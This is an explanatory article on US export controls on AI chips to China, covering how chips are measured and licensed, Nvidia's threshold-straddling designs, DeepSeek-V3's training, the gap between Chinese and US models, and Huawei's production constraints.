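# Export controls on AI chips and more graduated alternatives

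## How chip export controls work and why they are used to govern AI

An export control is a legal rule that prohibits sending a listed item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to AI chips, the processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The original control was a cut-off that aimed to deny a whole country all chips above a set level of performance. Some later rules and many proposals are graduated instead, with restrictions that depend on the number of chips, the customer, where the chips are located or what they are used for. It is still disputed whether graduated controls could replace the cut-off, and for which of its purposes.

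### Why chips became the point of control

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running models. A government that wants to slow or steer a rival's AI could in principle act on any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full explanation of why compute is the practical choice. The United States had begun restricting chip exports sixteen months earlier, and the paper cites those controls as proof that governments can govern compute, but expressly not as proof that they are doing it wisely.

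Large-scale computing is hard to hide. According to the paper, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the largest class, likely above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can unplug it, and while one developer uses it another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone can copy a published method for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Finally, officials can measure chips, unlike talent, by counting them and reading their specifications.

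Export controls can reach most of the world's supply of AI chips by binding a handful of firms, all in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured about 90% of the most advanced chips made under contract in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

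Chip export controls can constrain AI developers because frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, require many chips. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips, so a limit on quantity can hold them back even when some chips get past the controls.

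The case for controlling chips is strong for large training runs and mass deployment, but it gets weaker as the compute needed for a dangerous use falls. A trained model is a file, and running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips. Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for a given ability, and a specialised military system may need little to begin with.

### How the law measures a chip

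The controls need a number to separate an AI chip from an ordinary processor. US law uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length corrects for that. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the rate, so the product is almost the same. The law uses the ordinary "dense" rate. Nvidia's brochures often show a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros.

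| Nvidia chip | Peak rate, 8-bit (trillions per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay just below the export control thresholds of October 2023. The strictest tier starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and a lower tier starts at 2,400 for a chip of the H20's size. By Nvidia's own specifications, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so it needed no licence when Nvidia introduced it.

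TPP does not account for memory speed, which largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text from a trained model. The H20 has 15% of an H100's processing performance but faster memory, so a buyer who wants to run models loses much less by using an H20 than the TPP figures suggest.

BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure because it no longer distinguished cheap clusters of off-the-shelf processors from special-order machines of real military interest. In January 2026, BIS added a second threshold for chips bound for China, a limit on memory bandwidth. Thresholds of this kind need regular revision, and each revision gives chip designers a new limit to design around.

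### One sale, step by step

An exporter with an order for 1,000 H200s first classifies the chip. The H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832, which puts it well within 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US control list.

Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, describes the current requirements. Exporters need a licence for Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and for two other lists of countries of concern. They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user not allowed to have it. In those five countries, sales to buyers with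 a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. If the 1,000 chips are going to a German buyer in Frankfurt that belongs to a company in Shenzhen, the exporter needs a licence. This ownership test dates from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS restated it in May 2026 because companies were unsure what still applied after the agency decided not to enforce a different rule.

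The last check is on how the chips will be used. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

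When an export needs a licence, BIS's review policy affects how likely it is to be approved. For D:5 destinations the usual policy has been a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to grant the licence. Case-by-case review is less strict. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, qualify, while the B200 exceeds both limits. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

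The January rule treats the same customer differently depending on where it takes delivery. An H200 shipped from the United States to a company in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but one shipped to that company's subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. The application must state the order's combined total processing performance, which is about 15.8 million for 1,000 H200s, and include a purchase order. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally limits the licence to the quantity in that purchase order.

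The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to chips made abroad, such as the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they never enter the United States. Under the October 2023 revision by BIS (2023), a foreign-made item falls under US controls if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself such a product. All advanced chip factories rely on equipment of this kind. In November 2026 BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule for AI chips.

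The rule makes foreign factories responsible for screening chip orders. In 2023, BIS told them to treat an order from a company based in a D:5 country as a warning sign if the chip has more than 50 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth memory. Factories now carry a heavier burden because, according to Morrison Foerster, an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is presumed to be a controlled AI chip. The November rule left factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption. BIS also added high-bandwidth memory to the control list in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. This arrangement lasts only as long as factories need American technology.

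### Four aims

Supporters of the controls want different things from them, and the aims come apart in practice.

The official justification has always begun with military use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) pointed to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to the modernisation of the armed forces. This strategy makes a country-wide ban look necessary, because there is little point in screening customers one by one if any civilian company may pass its chips or models to the army. BIS has since partly moved away from this position, in effect accepting that some uses can be told apart. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

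A second aim is to keep a lead in frontier AI. In January 2026, BIS wrote of maintaining American "technological superiority" and ensuring that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. On this view, selling chips even to a blameless civilian laboratory in Beijing counts as a loss if the laboratory uses them to train a better model.

Some people who worry more about AI itself than about China hope the controls will allow more time for safety work. A developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release for testing without a less careful rival overtaking it. Sastry and colleagues list changing the pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute policy, though they disagree with each other about whether this is desirable. But a lead improves safety only if the developer uses the extra time for safety work, and not to train a larger model.

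The remaining aim is bargaining power, which conflicts with the other aims because a government can trade away a restriction only if it is willing to sell the chips. For bargaining, keeping a rival dependent on imports can be more useful than cutting it off. Sastry and colleagues cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that Washington acted too early and would have done better to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate. They also cite Gregory Allen's reply that China was working towards independence long before October 2022.

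A control can therefore achieve one aim and fail at another. A cut-off could hold China's best laboratories a year behind, yet the Chinese army might still have every chip it needs for targeting or surveillance, because it would need only a few thousand and smugglers can move that many. If the United States sold chips freely, it would keep China dependent on them but give up some of its lead. Evidence that Chinese models are behind or catching up is directly relevant to the second aim, keeping that lead, and only loosely relevant to the others.

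### Blunt, graduated and verifiable

Sastry and colleagues list the costs of broadly denying chips to a country, including higher tension between states, a stronger incentive for that country to build its own chips, and the loss of beneficial uses there. They call for research into "more refined alternatives". A control can be refined in several ways, and most existing rules combine blunt and graduated measures.

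Export controls can vary by chip performance, quantity, customer, location and use, of which performance is the oldest criterion. The January 2026 rule is less blunt than a single performance threshold, because BIS reviews applications for chips in a middle band and presumes it will refuse those in an upper band. The same rule limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Rules based on the customer can single out a parent company or an army supplier, and rules based on location can treat Malaysia differently from Germany. Use is the criterion closest to what governments worry about. The exemption for recommender systems is based on use. A chip could also be designed to restrict use, by making it unable to connect to the thousands of others needed for a large training run, and BIS invited proposals for this in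 2023.

A government can later grant an export licence it has refused, but it cannot recall a chip after allowing its export. Rented compute falls between these cases because the provider can end access in minutes. The effects of a control are harder to undo than the control itself. For example, if a ban persuades the Chinese government to fund a domestic chip industry, the factories will remain after the ban is lifted.

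Graduated rules are harder to enforce than a flat ban because someone has to check whether the buyer is keeping to the terms. Compliance is verifiable when a party that does not trust the buyer can confirm it from evidence that the buyer cannot easily fake. Under the January rule, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from the batch to confirm its performance before the chips leave the United States. This is about as strong as such evidence gets. Once the chips are in China, the rule relies on the customer to screen its own remote users and keep out those who are not allowed access, so BIS has much less evidence of compliance.

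The dimensions, too, differ in how easy they are to check. Performance and quantity are easy to check at the point of sale. Ownership is harder, and in 2023 BIS was asking companies whether they could obtain the information needed to identify a buyer's ultimate parent. Location is easy to check on delivery but difficult a year later. Use is the hardest to check, because satellite images of a data centre do not show what its chips are computing, and monitoring from inside raises concerns about privacy and commercial secrecy.

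Who does the checking also matters. BIS can rely on a test laboratory in California, but the Chinese government learns nothing from it about American data centres. A limit that bound both countries would need evidence that both trusted.

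## The 2022 ban on chips for China and the models Chinese companies trained under it

BIS published its first rule against AI chip sales to China in October 2022, with a presumption of denial for most licence applications. The rule's entry for chips took effect on October 21. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to track its own citizens. A year later, the agency rewrote the threshold because Nvidia was selling China two chips that fell just outside it. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used one of these chip models to train an AI model close to the best American ones. This does not clearly show that the controls failed, though many people took it as proof that they had.

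### A threshold with two conditions

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if its TPP was 4,800 or more and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes (GB) per second, counting both directions and leaving out links to memory.

Developers train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results at every step. If the links between chips are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A graphics chip working alone in one computer hardly needs fast links. An export rule based on link speed can therefore, in principle, restrict chips suited to large clusters without restricting others.

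Nvidia's A100, its top AI chip of 2020, only just met both conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* gives its advertised peak as 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The law counts the dense rate, which is half that, and multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992. The A100's links carry exactly 600 GB per second.

Since a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the rule by changing one. It lowered the A100's link speed to 400 GB per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then lowered the link speed of the H100, which runs at 900 GB per second, and called that version the H800. Apart from the links, the new chips are basically the same as the originals, according to Del Sozzo et al. (2026), who compiled the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre processors. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's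 clear test" and cannot be programmed to exceed the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. The A800 was already in production in the third quarter of 2022.

It isn't clear how much the slower links slow a buyer's work. Tom's Hardware relayed a Chinese report that the A800 runs at 70% of the A100's speed. That can't be true of the peak rate if the processor is unchanged, though a job that moves a lot of data between chips might run that slowly. Good engineers can recover some of the lost speed by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are calculating. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper that calls hardware-centred export controls futile, argues that the officials who set the link threshold had not properly considered which models a developer could train on chips below it.

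### What performance density added

BIS came to much the same view. In October 2023 it reported that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it replaced the threshold with effect from 17 November. The link test disappeared. (In reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping the test, but the new entry doesn't contain one, and a law firm's summary, the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023), confirms the removal.) In its place BIS put a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area:

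performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic (in square millimetres)

A data-centre chip now falls into the strictest tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, regardless of how fast it connects to other chips, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
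|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The A800 and H800 fail the new test on processing performance alone. BIS added density to stop the next workaround, which was to buy more, smaller chips. A chip with half the processing performance and half the area of an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would still need a licence. An H100 would have to be split into ten chips before the TPP of each fell below 1,600.

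Designers can lower a chip's performance density by spreading less performance over more silicon. The H20 is as large as an H100 but far less powerful, so its density is only 2.9. The lower tier of the 2023 rule starts at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, so the H20 fell outside that tier too. Its links run at 900 GB per second, the same as the H100's, because the new rule no longer limited link speed. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia's new chips for China as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density.

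A fixed ceiling becomes more restrictive over time. Del Sozzo et al. fitted a growth curve to Nvidia's best data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance doubled about every 16 months. While the ceiling stays the same, the best chip China can buy without a licence falls further behind the best chip sold elsewhere. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that this would put China under growing pressure to try every way around the controls.

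### DeepSeek-V3, trained on H800s

DeepSeek, a laboratory backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. SemiAnalysis later combined four benchmarks from that period into one score, counting the best result on each as 100. V3 scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months before V3, scored 95.5. The programmer Simon Willison judged V3 comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out that June.

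DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for just under 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. As Heise's *DeepSeek* explains, the company assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and estimated the cost at about $5.6 million. That figure was repeated around the world, usually without the assumptions behind it.

The chip-hours are believable, and a reader can check them. V3 is a "mixture of experts": it has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

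6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Over 2.8 million chip-hours, that comes to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is a sixth of the H800's peak on 8-bit numbers and an ordinary rate for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used more detailed formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. It concluded that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws, which relate a model's size and data to the compute it needs.

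Willison compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million chip-hours to train on a similar amount of text, about 11 times as many as V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from the design of the model, since Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. DeepSeek therefore got about as much useful calculation out of an hour on an H800 as Meta got from an hour on an H100. This comparison somewhat overstates the H800's performance, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers that Meta used. Still, although the H800's slower links made the engineering harder, DeepSeek was good enough at it to run the chips at a normal rate.

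The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek itself warned that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* makes the same point and adds that only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of optimisation well. A rental price also doesn't show how many chips a company must have on hand for the experiments before the final run, which is what matters most for export controls. Heise reports that SemiAnalysis thought the published figure was probably a small part of the total cost.

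As early as July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. This is only one founder's remark, but it is hard to see what Liang would have gained by inventing it.

Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until 23 October 2023, which is the most important fact for judging V3 as a test of the controls. Nvidia disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the US government told it that day that the new licence requirement applied to the H800 immediately, ahead of the rule's general start in November. V3 therefore shows that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn, but it is much weaker evidence of what a Chinese laboratory can do when it can't get chips of that class.

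### How far behind Chinese models are

Later models are better evidence for that. The research institute Epoch AI directly measures the gap between the two countries as the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model reaching it. The scores come from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

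Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first matched an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open-weight model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

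These measurements don compare China with the United States, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so the best Chinese model on sale can't be further behind than Kimi is. On this index, the Chinese lag was therefore three months or less in early December 2026. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would lengthen the true lag.

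How close Chinese models are to the best American ones depends a good deal on the test. Companies choose which public benchmarks to report, and they can train towards them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private, and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on those eight, compared with 4 to 6 months on the public ones. In computer security, Barry finds a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model in that field is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

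A lag measured in months can shrink without anyone catching up, because the same difference in ability amounts to fewer months when progress speeds up. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. In 2024 and 2025 the frontier took about six months to gain 8 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag, 4.4 months, by measuring how long a task, timed by how long it takes people, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months at the closed frontier, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

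Chinese models seem to lag by about three to seven months in general ability in 2026, and probably by more on tests that developers can't prepare for.

### The gap in computing power

The difference in compute is far larger. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast the total processing power of the AI chips that each country could expect to receive from 2026 production. If China got no American chips, legally or by smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much. The range is wide because Nvidia's newest chips run much faster on 4-bit than on 8-bit numbers, and it isn't settled how far developers can use 4-bit numbers. If the US government allowed unlimited sales of the H200, IFP expected the American advantage to shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending also on Chinese demand.

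Those ratios mean China would get 2 to 5% of the two countries' combined new compute without American chips, and 13 to 45% with unlimited H200s. IFP argues for keeping the restrictions, and its low figure depends on its judgement that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can't make up for the missing American chips. The forecast covers only chips made in one year, and it leaves out chips already installed and any compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

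The forecast is puzzling given how good Chinese models are. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute behind notable models doubles every six months, so a 21-fold disadvantage equals 4.4 doublings, or more than two years. China would be that far behind if the quality of a country's best model depended only on its supply of new chips, but the actual gap is much smaller.

Part of the answer is that models are trained by individual companies, which use most of their chips for other things. A large share of American compute goes to serving customers and running experiments. A Chinese company with a small fraction of its country's total can still gather enough chips for one large training run. Benchmarks measure what a single copy of a model can do, not how many copies a company can run. A shortage of compute should therefore first limit how many users and automated agents Chinese companies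 can serve and how many ideas they can test, and only later hurt their benchmark rankings.

### Do strong Chinese models show that the controls failed?

Whether a shortage of chips holds AI developers back is a separate question from whether the controls produced a shortage. People who argue that the controls failed because China has built the advanced AI they were meant to prevent confuse the two. Good Chinese models are evidence on the first question only if their makers were short of chips, and for several years they had other supplies.

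Some of those supplies were legal. The 2022 rule stopped new sales of listed chips but let Chinese companies keep the chips they already had. BIS decided against a long notice period, partly because buyers would have used it to stockpile components for supercomputers. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and, from early 2023, the H800, until the US government stopped both in October 2023. A chip bought in the summer of 2023 may well still be running, but it matters less each year as newer chips get faster. One Nvidia B200 has the processing performance of 2.3 H800s.

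Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which was legal until November 2026, and smugglers brought restricted chips into China. In its 2023 rule, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so it extended the licence requirement to many more countries. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues noted serious doubts about the controls' targeting and enforcement.

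A critic can fairly reply that export controls should be judged with their loopholes included. If Chinese developers got enough chips through those loopholes, the policy failed, whatever a perfect version might have achieved. This criticism is right about the period up to October 2023, at least for the H800, but it supports closing loopholes as much as abandoning the controls.

Companies can also train good models with few chips by designing them more efficiently, which export controls can't prevent. V3 needed an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too. When both sides share an efficiency gain, each needs less compute for a given ability, but the side with more compute still has an advantage.

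That leaves distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model belongs to an American company, that company's chips in effect provide part of the computing power for training the new one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

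Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several. Outsiders can't check either claim without knowing how much material the companies collected and how well their models would have done without it. If the official is right, chip controls could be holding back China's ability to advance on its own, even though leaderboards barely show it. But the source of a model's abilities matters little to someone worried about what the Chinese army can do with it.

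### Does the remaining gap show that they worked?

The fact that Chinese models are still behind doesn't prove that the controls keep them there, as supporters of the controls sometimes assume. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it can't show whether the gap grew when the controls arrived. American companies might have led anyway, because they had a head start and more money. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) treats the long-term contest as a question of economics more than of ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment.

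Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, and its Ergo model led the American open-weight models on 3 December 2026. Yet Raschka found Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. One model proves little, and Amazon may have had other priorities, but Ergo shows that a model can lag by several months even when its developer faces no export controls or chip shortage.

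Distillation also causes a lag, because a company can't learn from a model's answers until the model is available, and it then needs time to collect them and train on them. A company that relied on distillation would trail by some months even with unlimited chips.

Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead and wanted "as large a lead as possible", according to a comment that BIS printed with its 2023 rule. A lead of three to seven months is not large by that standard. It would give a careful American developer a little time for safety testing, but it would do almost nothing to deny China a given ability permanently, since China would have it within the year.

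### What a fair comparison would need

Measuring the effect of the controls requires estimating what would have happened without them. A researcher would first have to pick an outcome, because the effect on the best public model may differ from the effect on the number of users served or on military systems. They would then have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, based on the companies' orders and budgets before each rule and on how many chips Nvidia could have supplied. IFP's scenarios with and without H200 sales are a start, but they cover only compute. The researcher would still have to estimate how much better the models would have been with the extra chips, which requires data on experiments and failed runs that companies rarely publish.

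A researcher judging the controls should subtract the effect of DeepSeek's efficiency methods if the company would have developed them anyway, but count them as one result of the controls if it developed them because chips were scarce. The same applies to distillation and to whatever the Chinese government spent on its own chip industry in response. Liang's complaint about supply suggests that scarcity mattered at DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how much of the engineering was due to scarcity.

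Comparing companies would help show whether the controls worked. Chinese laboratories differed in how many chips they had in stock and how many they rented abroad, so a new restriction should have hurt some more than others. If the most exposed laboratories then fell behind the rest, and behind companies elsewhere with similar budgets and unrestricted access to chips, the case that the controls worked would be much stronger.

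The November 2026 rule on rented compute may provide a test of this kind. EconoTimes, a minor outlet, predicted in *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might slip to 2027, and that Moonshot might go from a major release every six months to one every twelve or more. The article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on training with their outputs, so two of the possible causes of a slowdown changed at nearly the same time. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, telling which change was responsible will require data from inside the companies.

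## Huawei and China's own production of AI chips

Critics of the chip ban argue that it is building up the industry that Washington wanted to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy elsewhere, and the largest domestic seller is Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment that also designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts the company's revenue from AI chips at about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. But the amount of computing power Huawei can sell is limited, because it still depends on machines and parts that China can't yet make well or in large numbers.

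### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory prints circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining patterned light on it. It repeats this layer by layer, etching and depositing material in between, and then cuts the wafer into rectangular logic dies. Other factories make memory dies and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base and seals them into one chip.

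China's first constraint is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Its leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, can't get extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

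The next constraint is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to catch one:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone chip, assuming that 70% of the dies work. At the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, which would have a yield of 18% by the same calculation. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two dies of about 400 mm², which would have a yield of 35%. The exact percentages mean little because the 70% is an assumption, but the difference between them shows why Huawei would shrink its dies when it moved production to SMIC, even if that reduced performance somewhat.

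China is strongest in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms for decades, and US rules don't cover many of the newest packaging tools. Huawei hopes to use this strength to get around the limits of lithography by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030. By then Nvidia should have been selling stacked chips with much denser layers for two years.

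### The equipment controls and the memory rule

BIS has controlled exports of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and it extended the controls to more equipment a year later. American rules alone couldn't have done much, because the most important machines come from allied countries. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet ones.

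The three countries' rules don't match. To stack memory or logic chips, a factory has to etch deep vertical holes through the silicon for the wiring between layers. Epoch AI lists the tools that the American company Lam Research makes for this step as controlled, and those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. With a gap like this, Lam loses the sale but the Chinese factory can still buy the tool it needs. *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts such differences in the rules for American and allied companies among the main weaknesses of the controls.

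In December 2024 BIS tried to close some of the gaps. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made tools, including some covered only because they contain a chip made using American technology. BIS exempted tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies, so the countries that mattered most kept control of their own exports. The same rule required licences for HBM exports, and exporters had to comply from 31 December.

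Chinese companies anticipated the memory rule and bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Ascend 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses, more than Huawei made in 2025. The rule therefore had little effect at first, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

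Memory became the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips because its output of logic dies grew faster than its supply of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory.

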